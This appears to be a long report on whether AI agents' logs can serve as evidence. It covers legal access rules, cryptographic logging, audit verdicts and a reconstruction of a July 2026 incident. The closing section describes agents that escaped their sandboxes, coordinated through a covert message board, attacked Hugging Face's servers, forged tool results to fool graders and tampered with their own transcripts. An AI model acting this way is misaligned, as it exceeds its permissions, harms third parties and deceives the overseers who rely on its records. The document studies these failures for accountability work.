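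METR faced a similar difficulty when it investigated the July 2026 break-in. *METR DFIR Role*, a critical blog post (Ottenheimer, 2026), reports that METR, on its first two visits, worked from 285 transcripts that OpenAI had picked by searching for signs of intrusion. Transcripts chosen this way can show how agents broke in, but not how many declined to or what other misconduct the search missed.

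Investigators also change direction as they learn. Once the auditor finds the email to the press address, she will want to search for other emails approved by a click, which a fixed export doesn't let her do. If she has to send each new query to the firm's engineers, the firm learns what she suspects. Querying the logs directly lets her run new searches, but the firm may still learn what she suspects if it logs them.

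### What the law lets each reviewer see

A reviewer's legal rights depend largely on who she is.

| Reviewer | What she can obtain | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| EU market surveillance authority | A high-risk system's logs, on a reasoned request | The provider must control the logs |
| Deployer | Whatever its contract with the provider allows | No general right to the provider's copy |
| Party to a US federal lawsuit | Relevant logs that the other side holds or controls | Cost, and court orders that protect confidentiality |
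| Person harmed by a defective product in the EU | Relevant evidence, once the claim is plausible | Only certain kinds of harm |
| Person whose data are in the log | A copy of those data, and who received them | Not the rest of the log |

Market surveillance authorities, the national bodies that enforce the AI Act, have the most direct right of access to logs, under Article 21, which applies to providers. A provider based outside the EU must appoint a representative inside it, and Article 22, in the text reproduced by Osborne Clarke, requires the representative's mandate to cover access to the logs. An authority in Dublin can therefore ask a Californian company's EU representative for the company's logs.

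Deployers often hold the logs, but Article 26 requires them only to cooperate with authorities, in a clause that does not mention logs. Authorities can instead use Article 74, which extends the EU's general powers over products to AI systems and their deployers. These powers include demanding data and inspecting premises without notice.

The Act does not cover testing before a system goes on the market, unless the testing takes place in real-world conditions. The July break-in began during an internal evaluation, so Article 21 might not have helped a European authority even if the agents had counted as high-risk.

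A deployer that needs evidence held by its provider has fewer rights. The provider of a high-risk system must explain how deployers can collect, store and interpret the system's logs, but it need not give them its own copy. If the provider processes personal data on the deployer's behalf, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, requires their contract to allow audits of that processing.

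In US federal courts, the parties can demand relevant logs from each other and subpoena them from outsiders such as a model provider. A judge can limit a request that costs too much, or restrict who sees the results, as in the dispute over ChatGPT's logs. In the EU, a new product liability directive covers software placed on the market after 9 December 2026. A person with a plausible claim for injury or damaged property can ask the court to order the company to disclose evidence. If the company does not comply, the court presumes that the product was defective unless the company proves otherwise, so companies have a good reason to keep logs that would clear them.

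Affected people can request their data under the GDPR without going to court. The company must normally answer within a month, and the EU's Court of Justice has ruled that it must usually name the actual recipients of the data if asked. If the leaked draft contained an employee's medical details, she could learn that they went to the competitor's lawyer. In 2023 the same court ruled that a Finnish bank's customer was entitled to know when and why staff had looked up his data, but not normally which employees had done so. The employee in the draft would get only her own data, in a copy that the firm prepared, so she could not check the log's signatures or look for other emails. The client has no such right if it is a company, because the GDPR protects only people.

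The AI Act also lets people request an explanation of some decisions made with high-risk systems. But the explanation is a summary written by the deployer, which is the party being audited. Surapani and colleagues argue that people should be able to trace, limit and later contest what an agent does on their behalf. They find that few documented deployments reliably allow all three.

### Reasoning traces that the provider withholds

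When OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024, it showed users a summary of the model's reasoning and withheld the raw trace. It cited user experience, competitive advantage and its wish to monitor the traces. Competitors could train their own models on raw traces. Publishing the traces could also make monitoring harder, because a company that shows them to customers has a reason to train its models to keep them presentable. The models might then learn to leave out what a monitor most needs to see.

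A summary is much weaker evidence than the raw trace. Suppose the raw trace shows that the agent took the lawyer's address from an instruction hidden in a document, but the summary includes only that the agent identified the recipient. The harness would log the summary accurately, and no check on the log could recover the missing detail.

In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic began to offer customers an encrypted copy of the reasoning, which the customer's harness sends back with its next request but cannot read. A customer that saves this copy may be able to keep the reasoning for longer than the provider does. But a reviewer can read it only if the provider still has the key and either agrees to use it or is ordered to by a court.

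Providers can show raw traces to a reviewer without publishing them. For a May 2026 report, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR test internal models with access to the models' reasoning. The companies could approve which non-public evidence METR disclosed, but had no editorial control.

### Opening three entries out of a thousand

The recorder that Bindschaedler and colleagues built encrypts the full content of each event (the payload) and chains only a short record of it. Each record contains the event's number, the time, the tool's name, a hash of the unencrypted payload and the hash of the previous record. An auditor with all thousand records can therefore check the whole chain without reading any emails.

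The recorder derives the encryption keys from one master secret with HKDF, a standard function that turns a secret and a label into a new key. If `K_t` is the key for batch t and `k_(t,i)` is the key for event i in that batch, then

`K_t = HKDF(master, t)`

`k_(t,i) = HKDF(K_t, i)`

HKDF, like a hash function, is infeasible to reverse, so a person with the key to one event cannot work out the key to its batch or to any other event.

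Suppose the auditor looks through the records and picks out three `send_email` events, numbers 212, 640 and 641. With 100 events to a batch, the first is in batch 3 and the other two are in batch 7. The firm gives her three event keys, the three encrypted payloads and an inclusion proof for each. For each event, she then takes four steps:

1. Decrypt the payload with its key.
2. Hash the result and compare it with the payload hash in the record.
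3. Hash the record and combine it with the seven hashes in the inclusion proof to get the root of the batch's tree.
4. Combine this root with the result for the previous batch, and compare the answer with the value on the blockchain.

If everything matches, she knows that she has read what the recorder stored, and the other 997 payloads are still closed to her.

If she obtained the key to batch 7, she could derive the keys to all 100 events in it, because the records contain the event identifiers. The master secret would let her decrypt all thousand payloads and any later ones that used the same secret. Either disclosure would destroy the privacy of those events but not the log's integrity, because the operator has already lodged values that depend on the original content.

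The records also limit what an auditor can search for. They include the tool's name but not the recipient, so she would have to open every `send_email` event to find every email to the competitor.

### Deleting personal data by destroying its key

A person may ask the firm to erase her data from the log. The GDPR lets the firm refuse if it needs the data for a legal claim, but otherwise it may have to comply. Deleting every copy is difficult when some are in backups or write-once storage, but if the content is encrypted, destroying the key makes them all unreadable.

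With derived keys, deleting the key to a single event doesn't erase the event, because anyone with the batch key can compute the deleted key again. Bindschaedler and colleagues therefore say that the operator must destroy or re-encrypt the batch key material. The master secret can also regenerate the batch key. To erase event 640, the firm would have to save separate keys for the other 99 events in batch 7 and for all the other batches, then destroy both the batch key and the master secret. Giving every event its own random key would make erasure much simpler, but the firm would have more keys to store and protect. Neither method erases a decrypted copy that an auditor has already made.

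After the key is gone, a reviewer can still verify the record of the event but can no longer read the payload. An auditor who kept an exact copy of the decrypted payload could still prove what the firm had logged, because the copy's hash would match the recorded one. Someone who guessed the whole payload could confirm the guess in the same way. A random value inside the payload prevents such guessing, as long as that value is lost along with the rest of the payload.

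Bindschaedler and colleagues say that whether key destruction satisfies the GDPR depends on the jurisdiction, the retention policy and whether the remaining details can be linked to a person. In a firm where only Alvarez was working at 10:02, the time and the tool's name might be enough to identify him.

### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true without revealing the data behind it. A firm could in principle prove that every email in its March log had a matching grant without disclosing any recipients. Bindschaedler and colleagues leave such proofs to future work.

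Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) describes FlashProve, a working system for proving a narrower claim. A provider commits to a model and then proves that this model produced a particular response. A customer could use the proof to check that nobody had substituted a cheaper model. The proof would help to establish which model wrote a tool call, but not whether the harness ran the call or what happened next. *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the open-source prototype has an overhead of 70 to 95 times. Proving every response of a busy agent would therefore take a lot of computation.

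### How much should investigators see?

On 28 July 2026, after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, METR proposed that companies systematically track such incidents and let independent researchers lead, or at least closely review, investigations of the worst ones. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR wants these researchers to have access to complete transcripts or environments, and to be able to interview staff, run every model involved, and use a language model to search the training data for similar behaviour.

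METR asks for this much because researchers can answer only some of its questions from a log. A good log could show which models took part, which safeguards were active and whether the agents colluded. To learn whether an agent would have done something worse in other circumstances, researchers would have to run the model in similar situations. They might also need to retrain a model without part of its data to find out which training caused the behaviour. METR accepts that a full investigation could take weeks or months and suggests that narrower ones could establish the basic facts sooner.

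Aviation accident investigators can have wide access to evidence without publishing all of it. The US National Transportation Safety Board has the legal power to obtain flight recorders. The manufacturer's engineers help to interpret the data, but the board writes the conclusions. It releases written transcripts of the relevant parts of cockpit voice recordings but not the recordings themselves, and its reports cannot be used in lawsuits for damages. AI investigators have no comparable legal power. METR examines companies' systems by agreement, so a company can refuse if it dislikes the terms.

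Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that more of the evidence itself should be public, because there are no settled methods for measuring the risk of losing control of AI and safety standards cannot develop if everyone has to rely on opaque judgment. Anthropic replies that it shows evaluators more than it publishes because some information could help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive. Cotra's argument is strongest when a conclusion depends on an evaluator's judgment, as with a model's motives. A plain fact, such as who received an email, needs less public evidence, because a trusted reviewer can check the log entry and report the answer.

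Once the reviewer knows which entries she needs, opening only those addresses much of the privacy concern. To find them, she may have to read many irrelevant messages, and the best compromise is probably for her to read them on site under a duty of confidentiality.

The security objection is that every reviewer with a copy of the log is another target for thieves. METR's experience supports this. The evaluator disclosed in its *Updates* that attackers had stolen one of its keys for public models and later probed its public systems, though it believes they reached nothing sensitive. Ottenheimer adds that the thieves used about $600,000 of credits in three weeks before anyone noticed, and that a bug in METR's public transcript viewer exposed unpublished evaluation data. On-site access reduces this risk but makes the reviewer's checks harder to repeat.

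Trade secrets are harder to handle because the company usually decides what counts as one. The Court of Justice considered a similar conflict in 2025, after an Austrian woman was refused a mobile phone contract because of an automated credit check. It ruled that a company claiming trade secrecy must show the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which then decides how much the person may see. A similar rule for agents' logs would protect real secrets without giving the company under investigation the final decision. In METR's assessment of Anthropic, the company had the final decision on any non-public information.

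## What a reviewer can conclude from a deficient record

Most logs fall short on at least one of the five properties, but a reviewer can still use a deficient log to settle some questions. A log with missing entries may prove that an email was sent but not who asked for it. The table shows what remains in doubt when only one property fails.

| Property that fails | Did it happen? | Who did it? | In what order? | Was it authorised? | Why? |
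|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authenticity | Someone may have planted the entry | The name may be wrong | A planted entry can carry any time | The grant may belong to another agent | The reasoning may be another agent's |
| Integrity | Someone may have added or deleted the entry | Someone may have changed the name | Someone may have moved entries | Someone may have added the approval later | Someone may have edited the inputs |
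| Completeness | Unknown, if the log has no entry | Unknown, if the field is missing | Unknown events may lie between two entries | A missing grant may just be unlogged | The decisive input may be missing |
| Custody | One person may have edited both records | A suspect may have changed the name | Only outside checkpoints fix it | The approver may have edited the approval | Someone may have replaced the documents |
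| Access | Known only for the entries shown | The names may be blacked out | Excerpts hide what came between | The holder may withhold the policy or grant | The reviewer may see only a summary |

A log entry is evidence that an email went out only if the harness wrote it and nobody added it afterwards. If either condition is in doubt, the mail gateway's record can make up for the weakness, unless one administrator could edit both records. An incomplete log is still good evidence for the emails it lists, but it cannot show that there were no others. A reviewer who sees only excerpts cannot rule out other emails either, even if the full log is complete.

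To identify the sender, the reviewer needs a name that a system checked and that nobody has changed since. A shared account such as `mail-bot` doesn't identify the sender, however well the firm protects the log. An entry may also name the agent but omit the person it was working for. If the suspect's team could edit the log, even a plausible name is weak evidence. Redaction does less damage if the firm replaces each name with a consistent code, because the reviewer can then tell when the same person approved two emails.

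Someone can reorder the entries in a log without making any single entry false. If they move a late approval ahead of the email it was for, both entries still give the right names and details. With an incomplete log or a set of excerpts, a reviewer may know that the approval came before the email, but not whether someone withdrew it in between.

Authorisation takes the most evidence to establish, since the reviewer needs the policy in force, the grant, the exact details of the action and the order of events. If any of these is missing, the reviewer may be unable to tell whether the action was authorised. A missing grant does not prove that nobody approved the action, because the log of grants may itself be incomplete.

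Even a perfect log explains only part of why an agent acted. If the log is deficient, the firm may offer an explanation later. *Record Sufficiency* describes how US courts treat such explanations from government agencies. The courts judge a decision on the grounds the agency gave at the time. The agency may elaborate on those grounds afterwards but may not add new ones, because a reader cannot tell a late but honest reason from a rationalisation. The same caution applies when someone asks an agent in September about an email it sent in March. The model's only source of information about the email is the old log, if it has it, and it can only interpret that log as any other reader would.

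Software that checks whether every field is present will miss most of these problems. *Record Sufficiency* tested such a check on 164 versions of three invented decision records, each with one planted defect. The check rejected every version with a required field deleted and accepted all the others. It also accepted a record in which the claim, the rule and the scope were blank.

### Making a claim that an auditor can test

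Firms usually make claims about all of an agent's actions, such as "a person approves every external email". Zhao calls a claim auditable when four things are fixed before anyone reaches a verdict:

- the policy, and its version;
- the actions and the period that the claim covers;
- the records needed, which the auditor must be able to obtain, and who writes each of them;
- the rule for reaching a verdict.

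A reviewer can reject the claim "Our agent is safe" without opening a log. The claim about external emails also fails, so Zhao replaces it with a narrower one: whenever the agent emailed an attachment to an outside address in March, it complied with version 3 of policy P-7. Under this policy, the authorization server must issue a grant that specifies the recipient and the attachment's hash, and a signed-in person must approve the grant before the email goes out. One grant may cover several documents for the same recipient. The records are the agent's log, the server's log of grants and the gateway's log of deliveries.

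Fixing all this in advance stops either side from adjusting the claim to fit the evidence. Otherwise, a firm that already knew about the email to the press address could decide that its statement had covered only emails to clients.

A reviewer can reach one of three verdicts on a claim that an agent complied with a policy. The claim is *contradicted* if the records establish that the agent took an action within the claim's scope and that the action broke the policy. It is *supported* if there is evidence that the records captured every action within that scope, and each one complied. Otherwise it is *undecidable*, and the reviewer names the record that would have settled it.

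### Five states of the evidence

Zhao applies these verdicts to the firm's emails in five situations that differ in what the auditor has. The case is invented for teaching, and nobody ran an agent.

| State | Evidence | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| A | The agent's configuration, with no record of any run | March claim undecidable |
| B | Matching entries for the 4 March email in all three logs | This email met P-7 |
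| C | For the 6 March email to the press, a click in the chat window and a delivery, but no grant in a complete server log | This email broke P-7, so the March claim is contradicted |
| D | An email whose entry names no grant, from an hour for which the server's log is lost | Undecidable for this email |
| E | A valid, signed agent log with three emails, and a gateway log with four | Undecidable for the fourth email |

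In state A, the configuration includes an approval step but lets the agent email any address, although its task involves only one outside lawyer. An auditor could reasonably criticise such a broad permission. But the configuration shows only what the agent could do, so it can't settle the claim about what the agent did in March. The matching entries in state B account for one email, and every other March delivery still has to be matched.

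The server in state D lost an hour of its log when the firm moved its storage. No surviving record contains a grant for the email, but the lost hour may have contained one, so reporting a violation would be a mistake. Zhao has the auditor report the loss separately, as a failure of record-keeping.

State E also has no grant for the fourth email, and the server's log has no known gap. The verdict is still undecidable because several people and programs may use the account. The agent may have sent the email by a route that its harness doesn't log, the harness may have dropped the entry, or a person may have sent it, in which case the claim doesn't cover it. If the gateway had recorded which program connected to it, the auditor could probably tell. The press email doesn't raise this difficulty, because the agent's own log contains an entry for it.

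### A click is not a grant

The verdict on the press email depends on the difference between a confirmation and a grant. The confirmation in the agent's log contains only Alvarez's user name and a time. The party under audit wrote it, and it doesn't show which recipient or file was on the screen when somebody clicked. A grant comes from a separate server and specifies the recipient and file, so the gateway can compare it with the outgoing message. If the agent swapped the attachment after the approval, the hashes would no longer match.

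Existing guidance only partly supports the distinction. The IETF draft on agent identity requires a confirmation to be tied to a grant, but lets each firm decide which actions need confirmation. Zhao also notes that the draft's minimum list of audit log fields includes the action requested but not details such as the recipient. A firm could log everything on the list and still be unable to show that its emails met P-7.

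The evidence contradicts only the stricter claim that Zhao put in place of the firm's original statement. The original statement could still be true of the press email, since a person may well have approved it by clicking. A customer who heard only that "a person approves every external email" might be satisfied with a click, or might have expected something closer to a grant, so the firm should publish the precise version along with the slogan.

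One objection to strict approval is that people who have to approve every email soon stop reading what they approve. In response, Zhao proposes letting a person approve a limited batch, which takes fewer clicks and still lets an auditor check the approval against the deliveries.

### Two histories, one log

Zhao proves that an agent's own log can never support the claim that all its actions complied. Suppose an agent sends two emails in March, each with a valid grant. If it also sent a third without a grant and the harness didn't log it, the agent's log would be identical.

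An auditor who reads only this log has the same evidence in both cases, so she has to give the same verdict. "Supported" would be wrong for the second version and "contradicted" would be wrong for the first, so "undecidable" is the only verdict that is never wrong.

The auditor can tell the two versions apart only with a record that differs between them, such as a gateway log with three deliveries instead of two. Signatures, hash chains and checkpoints don't help, because they are the same in both.

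A similar argument applies to approvals. If only the harness records that a person approved an email, the harness could have written the same entry when nobody had approved it. If the server records an approval but not the recipient, the log would look the same even if the person had approved a different recipient.

### One exception is enough

The March claim is much easier to refute than to support. Suppose the agent sent 400 emails with attachments. If the auditor finds one that the agent certainly sent, and a complete log of grants contains none that covers it, the claim is false regardless of the other 399. If 399 emails have valid grants but she cannot determine whether the last one does, she cannot tell whether the claim is true.

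To support the claim, the reviewer needs to account for the whole month, but to contradict it she needs the log of grants to be complete only for the period in which somebody could have approved that email. She may not need the log at all if the rule simply forbids something. If the policy banned emails to the press, for example, the gateway's record of the delivery and evidence that the agent sent the email would be enough.

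The standard is also stricter than in most audits. Financial auditors usually test samples and tolerate small errors, and Zhao leaves both practices aside. A firm could make the more modest claim that at least 99% of its emails met P-7. A single exception would not refute this claim, and an auditor could test it with a random sample. She would have to draw the sample from the gateway's log, because a sample from the agent's log could not include an email that the harness had left out.

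An honest firm can end up worse off for keeping a complete log of grants, because auditors can use it to prove a violation. If a firm loses its log, the auditors can only conclude "undecidable".

### How safe are the assumptions?

The proofs assume, optimistically, that the audited party may omit entries but never invents them. Dai and colleagues easily made a harness insert sentences that its model had never written. *Record Sufficiency* cites a survey of 100 practitioners in which some described colleagues who adjusted the timing or content of records, or falsified them.

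This assumption matters most when the second record has little detail. If the gateway keeps only a count of the agent's emails, a harness that can invent entries could add a false one for each email it omits, and the totals would still match.

If log entries may be invented, the impossibility results still hold, because even more histories could have produced the same log. Findings of violation, however, become less secure. The gateway shows that the press email left the firm, but the evidence that the agent sent it comes from the agent's log. A firm has little reason to invent evidence against its own agent, but an employee who had sent the email himself from the shared account might have a strong reason to do so.

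Zhao also assumes that the independent writers keep accurate records that the audited party cannot change. In the example, the firm's identity team exports the log of grants and its IT department exports the gateway's log. This protects reasonably well against a mistake by the team that runs the agent, but much less well against a decision by the firm's management. And if the firm's authorization server lost a grant in a crash, as Shaw's test server lost decisions, the auditor would report a violation that never happened. She should ask for evidence that the log of grants is complete before she relies on a gap in it.

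A further assumption is that an approval from Alvarez's account comes from Alvarez. An agent that can use his browser while he is signed in might be able to approve its own grant, and the server would record the approval as his.

No one has yet tested the method on real records. Zhao suggests planting known violations in a complete set of records, deleting some of the evidence, and counting how often auditors reach the wrong verdict.

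### From one email to a run of 200 steps

A reviewer often wants to explain a whole run, which requires many more entries. Suppose a run has 200 steps and the harness records each one with probability 0.98, independently of the others. The chance that the log contains all 200 is 0.98²⁰⁰, or about 2%.

| Chance of capturing each step | Average steps missing | Chance that all 200 survive | Chance that five particular steps survive |
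|---|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 4 | 2% | 90% |
| 0.99 | 2 | 13% | 95% |
| 0.999 | 0.2 | 82% | 99.5% |
| 0.9999 | 0.02 | 98% | 99.95% |

A harness that loses one entry in fifty will almost never produce a complete record of a long run, but its logs are often adequate for a question that depends on a few entries. To record 95% of these runs completely, it could lose only about one entry in 3,900.

Losses of log entries are rarely independent, because most have a particular cause, such as a crash, an outage or faulty code, which tends to remove several entries at once. Nearly all the misleading logs that Dai and colleagues found came from SWE-agent, although it had written fewer than a quarter of the logs they checked. When SWE-agent rejected a reply with several tool calls, it left all of them out of the log.

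Many more runs stay complete when missing entries are clustered than when they are lost independently. Suppose a log covers 1,000 runs of 200 entries each, and 2% of the entries, or 4,000, are missing. If the losses were independent, only about 18 runs would be complete. If the entries were lost in blocks of 100 consecutive entries from the same run, the 40 blocks would affect at most 40 runs, leaving at least 960 complete.

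The runs with damaged logs may be the ones that people dispute. An agent is more likely to crash its harness when it does something unusual, and an intruder who takes over the logging machine will want to hide what comes next. A firm's average capture rate is therefore a poor guide to how much of a disputed run was logged. A separate rate for runs that crashed, timed out or included refused calls is more useful.

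### One missing link

A single lost entry can prevent a reviewer from determining the cause of an event. Suppose the agent reads a document with the lawyer's address at step 40, copies the address into a notes file at step 85, reads the notes at step 120 and emails the lawyer at step 150. The log has 199 of the 200 entries and is missing only the one for step 85. The reviewer can tell that the address was in the document and later in the notes, but Alvarez could have typed it into the notes himself. She therefore cannot say whether an instruction in the document or an employee caused the leak.

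According to *Auditable Agents*, such gaps are so damaging partly because logs usually record what each step did but not what it relied on, leaving the reviewer to infer the connections. If the entry for step 120 had also recorded who last changed the notes, it could have filled the gap.

The record of a chain of delegation can break in the same way. In an example from the paper, one agent gives a task to a second agent, which uses another company's add-on to call an outside service and receives sensitive data. The log contains the second agent's call, but not the first agent's request or the choice of add-on. A reviewer who relied only on this log would blame the second agent for a decision that may have been made elsewhere. Delegation tokens could identify the first agent, but only if somebody kept them.

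*Auditable Agents* measures the share of actions for which a reviewer can recover the whole chain. This share can be very low even when the log contains most of the links. The example has four handovers: user to first agent, first agent to second, second agent to add-on, and add-on to outside service. If the system always logs three of these and never logs the other, it captures 75% of the handovers but no complete chain. The reviewer can still use the logged links to show that the second agent called the service, even if she cannot show on whose behalf.

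*Auditable Agents* cites research in which agents that serve several people reused material saved for one user in work for another, with no attacker involved. If the log doesn't record what the agent saved and for whom, the reviewer may trace an action to the wrong person.

### Who pays when the log is silent?

A court has to decide for one side even when an auditor would call the question undecidable. Normally, whoever has to prove a fact loses if the evidence is insufficient. That is a poor result when the injured person has to prove what an agent did and the company held the only log.

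In US federal courts, Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure governs the loss of electronic evidence. The version in force since December 2015 applies only if all of the following are true, as *Rule 37(e)* (2015), an article in the journal *Judicature*, explains:

- a party should have preserved the information because a lawsuit was under way or reasonably foreseeable;
- the information is lost because that party failed to take reasonable steps to preserve it;
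- nobody can restore it or replace it from another source.

If the loss harms the other side, the judge may order measures no greater than necessary to cure the harm, such as letting the jury hear about the loss or barring the party from presenting certain evidence. The most severe sanctions require a finding that the party intended to deprive the other side of the evidence. The judge can then presume that the lost information was unfavourable, tell the jury that it may or must presume this, or decide the case against the party outright. Before the 2015 revision, several appeals courts allowed juries to infer from negligence alone that the lost information was unfavourable. *The Ubiquitous Role of the Specific "Intent to Deprive" Requirement* (Allman, 2024) describes the revision as an attempt to create a single standard.

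Rule 37(e) leaves large gaps for agents' logs. It provides no sanction if a log expires after 30 days and nobody could have foreseen a lawsuit by then. It also concerns the loss of existing information, so it probably doesn't cover events that the harness never logged. A firm that records very little may therefore face less risk under the rule than one that records everything and then loses some of it.

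A firm may be held responsible for a lost log even if another company stored it. Courts have treated a party as controlling data that it had a contractual right to obtain, and have sanctioned a party that stopped paying a storage company, which then deleted the data. By the same reasoning, a deployer that could have asked its model provider to save the inputs might be held responsible for not asking. But information that survives elsewhere does not count as lost, so an independent second record also protects the firm.

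In July 2026, The New York Times and other news organisations asked a federal judge to sanction OpenAI for allegedly deleting ChatGPT conversation logs. According to Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight*, they also accused OpenAI of hiding for two years that it had tools to search its training data and ChatGPT's outputs for their content.

On 3 December 2026, the US Department of Justice (2026) announced guidance on how federal prosecutors should evaluate compliance programmes at companies that develop or use AI, which the guidance calls "Super Intelligence". According to Robinson (2026), prosecutors should consider whether a company's records "permit a reliable account" of what its people and its AI did. They should also ask whether independent staff could reconstruct an agent's actions across several systems and companies, and whether a decision to use zero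 data retention was reasonable given the risks.

The guidance creates no new legal duties and requires no particular kind of log. If prosecutors find a company's controls deficient, that does not prove the company committed a crime. Poor records could still make it harder for the company to persuade them that its compliance programme worked.

### Disclosure and presumptions in the EU

EU law shifts more of the risk to the company. *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) makes manufacturers liable for defective products, including software, without proof of fault. It applies to products placed on the market after 8 December 2026. The Council of the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* changed the date from 9 December.

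The directive covers injury, damage to private property and the destruction of data that people don't use for work, but not a firm's leaked draft. Suppose a home assistant's agent deletes a family's photographs. If the owner presents enough evidence to make her claim plausible, the court must order the company to disclose the relevant evidence it has, limited to what is necessary and proportionate. According to the recitals in the text published by the Council of the European Union, the company may also have to compile new documents from that evidence. A court could therefore ask for a readable account of the agent's run as well as the raw log.

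The owner must normally prove the defect, the damage and the link between them. But the court must presume a defect in several situations, and three of them bear on logs:

- The company fails to disclose evidence as required.
- The product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of damage. The recitals give the example of a product without the logging functions that the law requires.
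- Proof is excessively difficult despite disclosure, because of technical complexity for instance, and the owner shows that a defect is likely. She need not explain how the AI system works.

The company may rebut each of these presumptions. It could show, for example, that another program had deleted the photographs.

These provisions don't clearly cover a log that the company deleted before the claim. The log is no longer at the company's disposal, so failing to produce it may not count as a failure to disclose. The home assistant is unlikely to be a high-risk system, so Article 12 of the AI Act would not require it to have logging functions. The owner would probably have to rely on the provision for excessive difficulty, and would still need some evidence that a defect was likely. She has three years to sue, starting when she knew or should have known about the damage, the defect and who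 was liable, so the company could easily have deleted the log before she found a lawyer.

A court can use a presumption to decide who pays damages, but the presumption does not establish what happened. Suppose an AI assistant deletes a user's photographs and the company withholds the log. The court may presume that the assistant was defective, but an investigator still cannot tell which command deleted the photographs or why the assistant ran it.

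### Does this punish innocent loss?

Companies object that such rules punish accidents. A storage migration can destroy an hour of entries by mistake, and a small firm may depend entirely on a vendor's system. In September 2026, a New York federal court sanctioned an affiliate of the insurer Allianz after a software vendor accidentally deleted relevant data, according to Law360's *Allianz Affiliate Hit With Sanctions Over Data Spoliation*.

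Harsh rules can also lead companies to keep too much data. Law Journal Newsletters (2016) reports that the 2015 revision of Rule 37(e) was partly a response to companies that stored huge amounts of data at great expense because they feared sanctions for negligent losses. Keeping too much of agents' logs would also reduce the privacy of the people whose letters and medical details are in them. A company might instead respond by logging as little as the law allows, which would leave reviewers with less evidence.

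If the company bears none of the consequences of a deficient log, the injured person bears all of them, though she had no say in how it was kept. The company chose the harness, the vendor and the retention period, and it can buy insurance or arrange a second record. Under Rule 37(e), courts also consider a party's resources and do not require perfect preservation.

A firm that took reasonable care but still lost log entries should not face a presumption that those entries were incriminating. As a fair compromise, it also should not be able to argue that it complied because the log shows no violation. To show that its agent complied, it should have to use other evidence, such as the gateway's record.

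## How investigators tested the records of the July 2026 Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well two of its models could attack software. The test, ExploitGym, gives an agent a program with a known flaw and asks it to break in through that flaw. OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents, each in a sandbox that should have cut it off from the internet and from the other agents. Many of the tasks were impossible, and agents that got stuck looked for ways to cheat. From 8 July they left each other messages in Artifactory, the internal store that supplied their software packages, and also used it to reach the internet. About 1,200 agents joined this message board. Around 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, where agents ran their own commands on production servers between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported the break-in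 on 16 July, when the company did not yet know whose agents were responsible. OpenAI connected the break-in to its own evaluation four days later.

Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist of the AI safety group Redwood Research, then spent six days at OpenAI's offices reconstructing what the agents had done. They published their findings on 26 August in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), which is unusually frank about the weaknesses in their evidence.

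### Two datasets and three visits

The investigators relied on two sets of records. The first was a copy of the message board, with about 1.2 million entries that began with the agents' usual prefix. Most were fragments of files that agents had split up to share. The fragments made up about 6,000 files, and there were also about 63,000 ordinary messages. The second set was about 1,300 transcripts, each containing one agent's actions and raw reasoning. Many were millions of tokens long.

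OpenAI handed over this evidence in stages.

| Visit | Evidence | What the investigators could do with it |
|---|---|---|
| 30–31 July | About 80 transcripts, then 200 more; the full message board arrived late on the last day | Write a draft without confident conclusions |
| 5–6 August | The same 285 or so transcripts and the full board | Estimate when actions happened, and start tracing messages to their authors |
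| 15–16 August | About 1,200 transcripts, some of which they already had | Trace nearly all messages, and work out how the agents' main projects developed |

Tracing on the second visit showed that the transcripts OpenAI had picked for signs of intrusion left out most of the attack's message traffic. The investigators took 100 random messages, 15 of which concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and traced only three of those 15 to an author in the transcripts. A sample that small is compatible with a true share of anywhere from 4% to 48%. OpenAI repeated the exercise with 2,000 messages, about 300 of them clearly about the attack, and traced 25% of those 300. Allowing for authors that the search had missed, it put the share at roughly 30%.

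The larger set also let the investigators correct mistakes. "PHASEONE" in the messages was an agent's name, not a phase of some project as they had thought, and a later agent with a similar name had coordinated the work of hundreds of others. Only on the third visit did the investigators learn that agents had successfully tampered with their own transcripts, which an earlier search for deception had missed, so they could not have warned readers about it in the draft they submitted on 7 August.

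### Authenticity: false results and borrowed names

The investigators found that agents had falsified some of their tool calls in at least 96 of the transcripts, or about 7%, so those transcripts did not show what happened at those points. They expect the true number to be somewhat higher because their search missed cases they already knew about. Every case they found was a small, obvious test by agents preparing to fool an automated grader. The agents assumed the grader would read their transcripts, but OpenAI had not set up the grading that way.

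A more ambitious forgery might leave no trace in the transcript. The investigators doubt that any agent managed one, because they would have expected to see some intermediate attempts. Their argument is reasonable, but it depends on a search that had already missed simpler cases.

OpenAI wrote in a technical report published the same day that none of the tampering it observed had affected the logs that its graders or monitors see. This is hard to reconcile with the false results in the transcripts it gave the investigators. Its graders and monitors may read a different log, or OpenAI may have been referring to other attempts, since the surrounding passage is largely about training. The investigators could not address the discrepancy because they did not see OpenAI's report before it came out.

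Any agent could post on the message board under any name. On 13 July one agent admitted that it had accidentally posted as another and set off an action. Some agents then began to sign their messages. By the end of that day 19 of them had published keys and signed 429 messages, fewer than 1% of the total. No issuer vouched for the keys, and at least one agent seems to have acted on a signed message without checking it.

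The investigators could establish authorship more reliably by finding a message from the board in an agent's transcript, at the point where the agent posted it. With the larger set of transcripts, they could do this for almost any message, and they found that a name usually belonged to a single agent.

### Integrity: a copy made a week later

OpenAI copied the message board on 20 July, a week after the attack on Hugging Face ended. By then, agents had enough control over the system that stored the board to change its contents. OpenAI reports that the agents obtained the means to forge administrator credentials for Artifactory on 13 July and took control of an underlying machine on 19 July.

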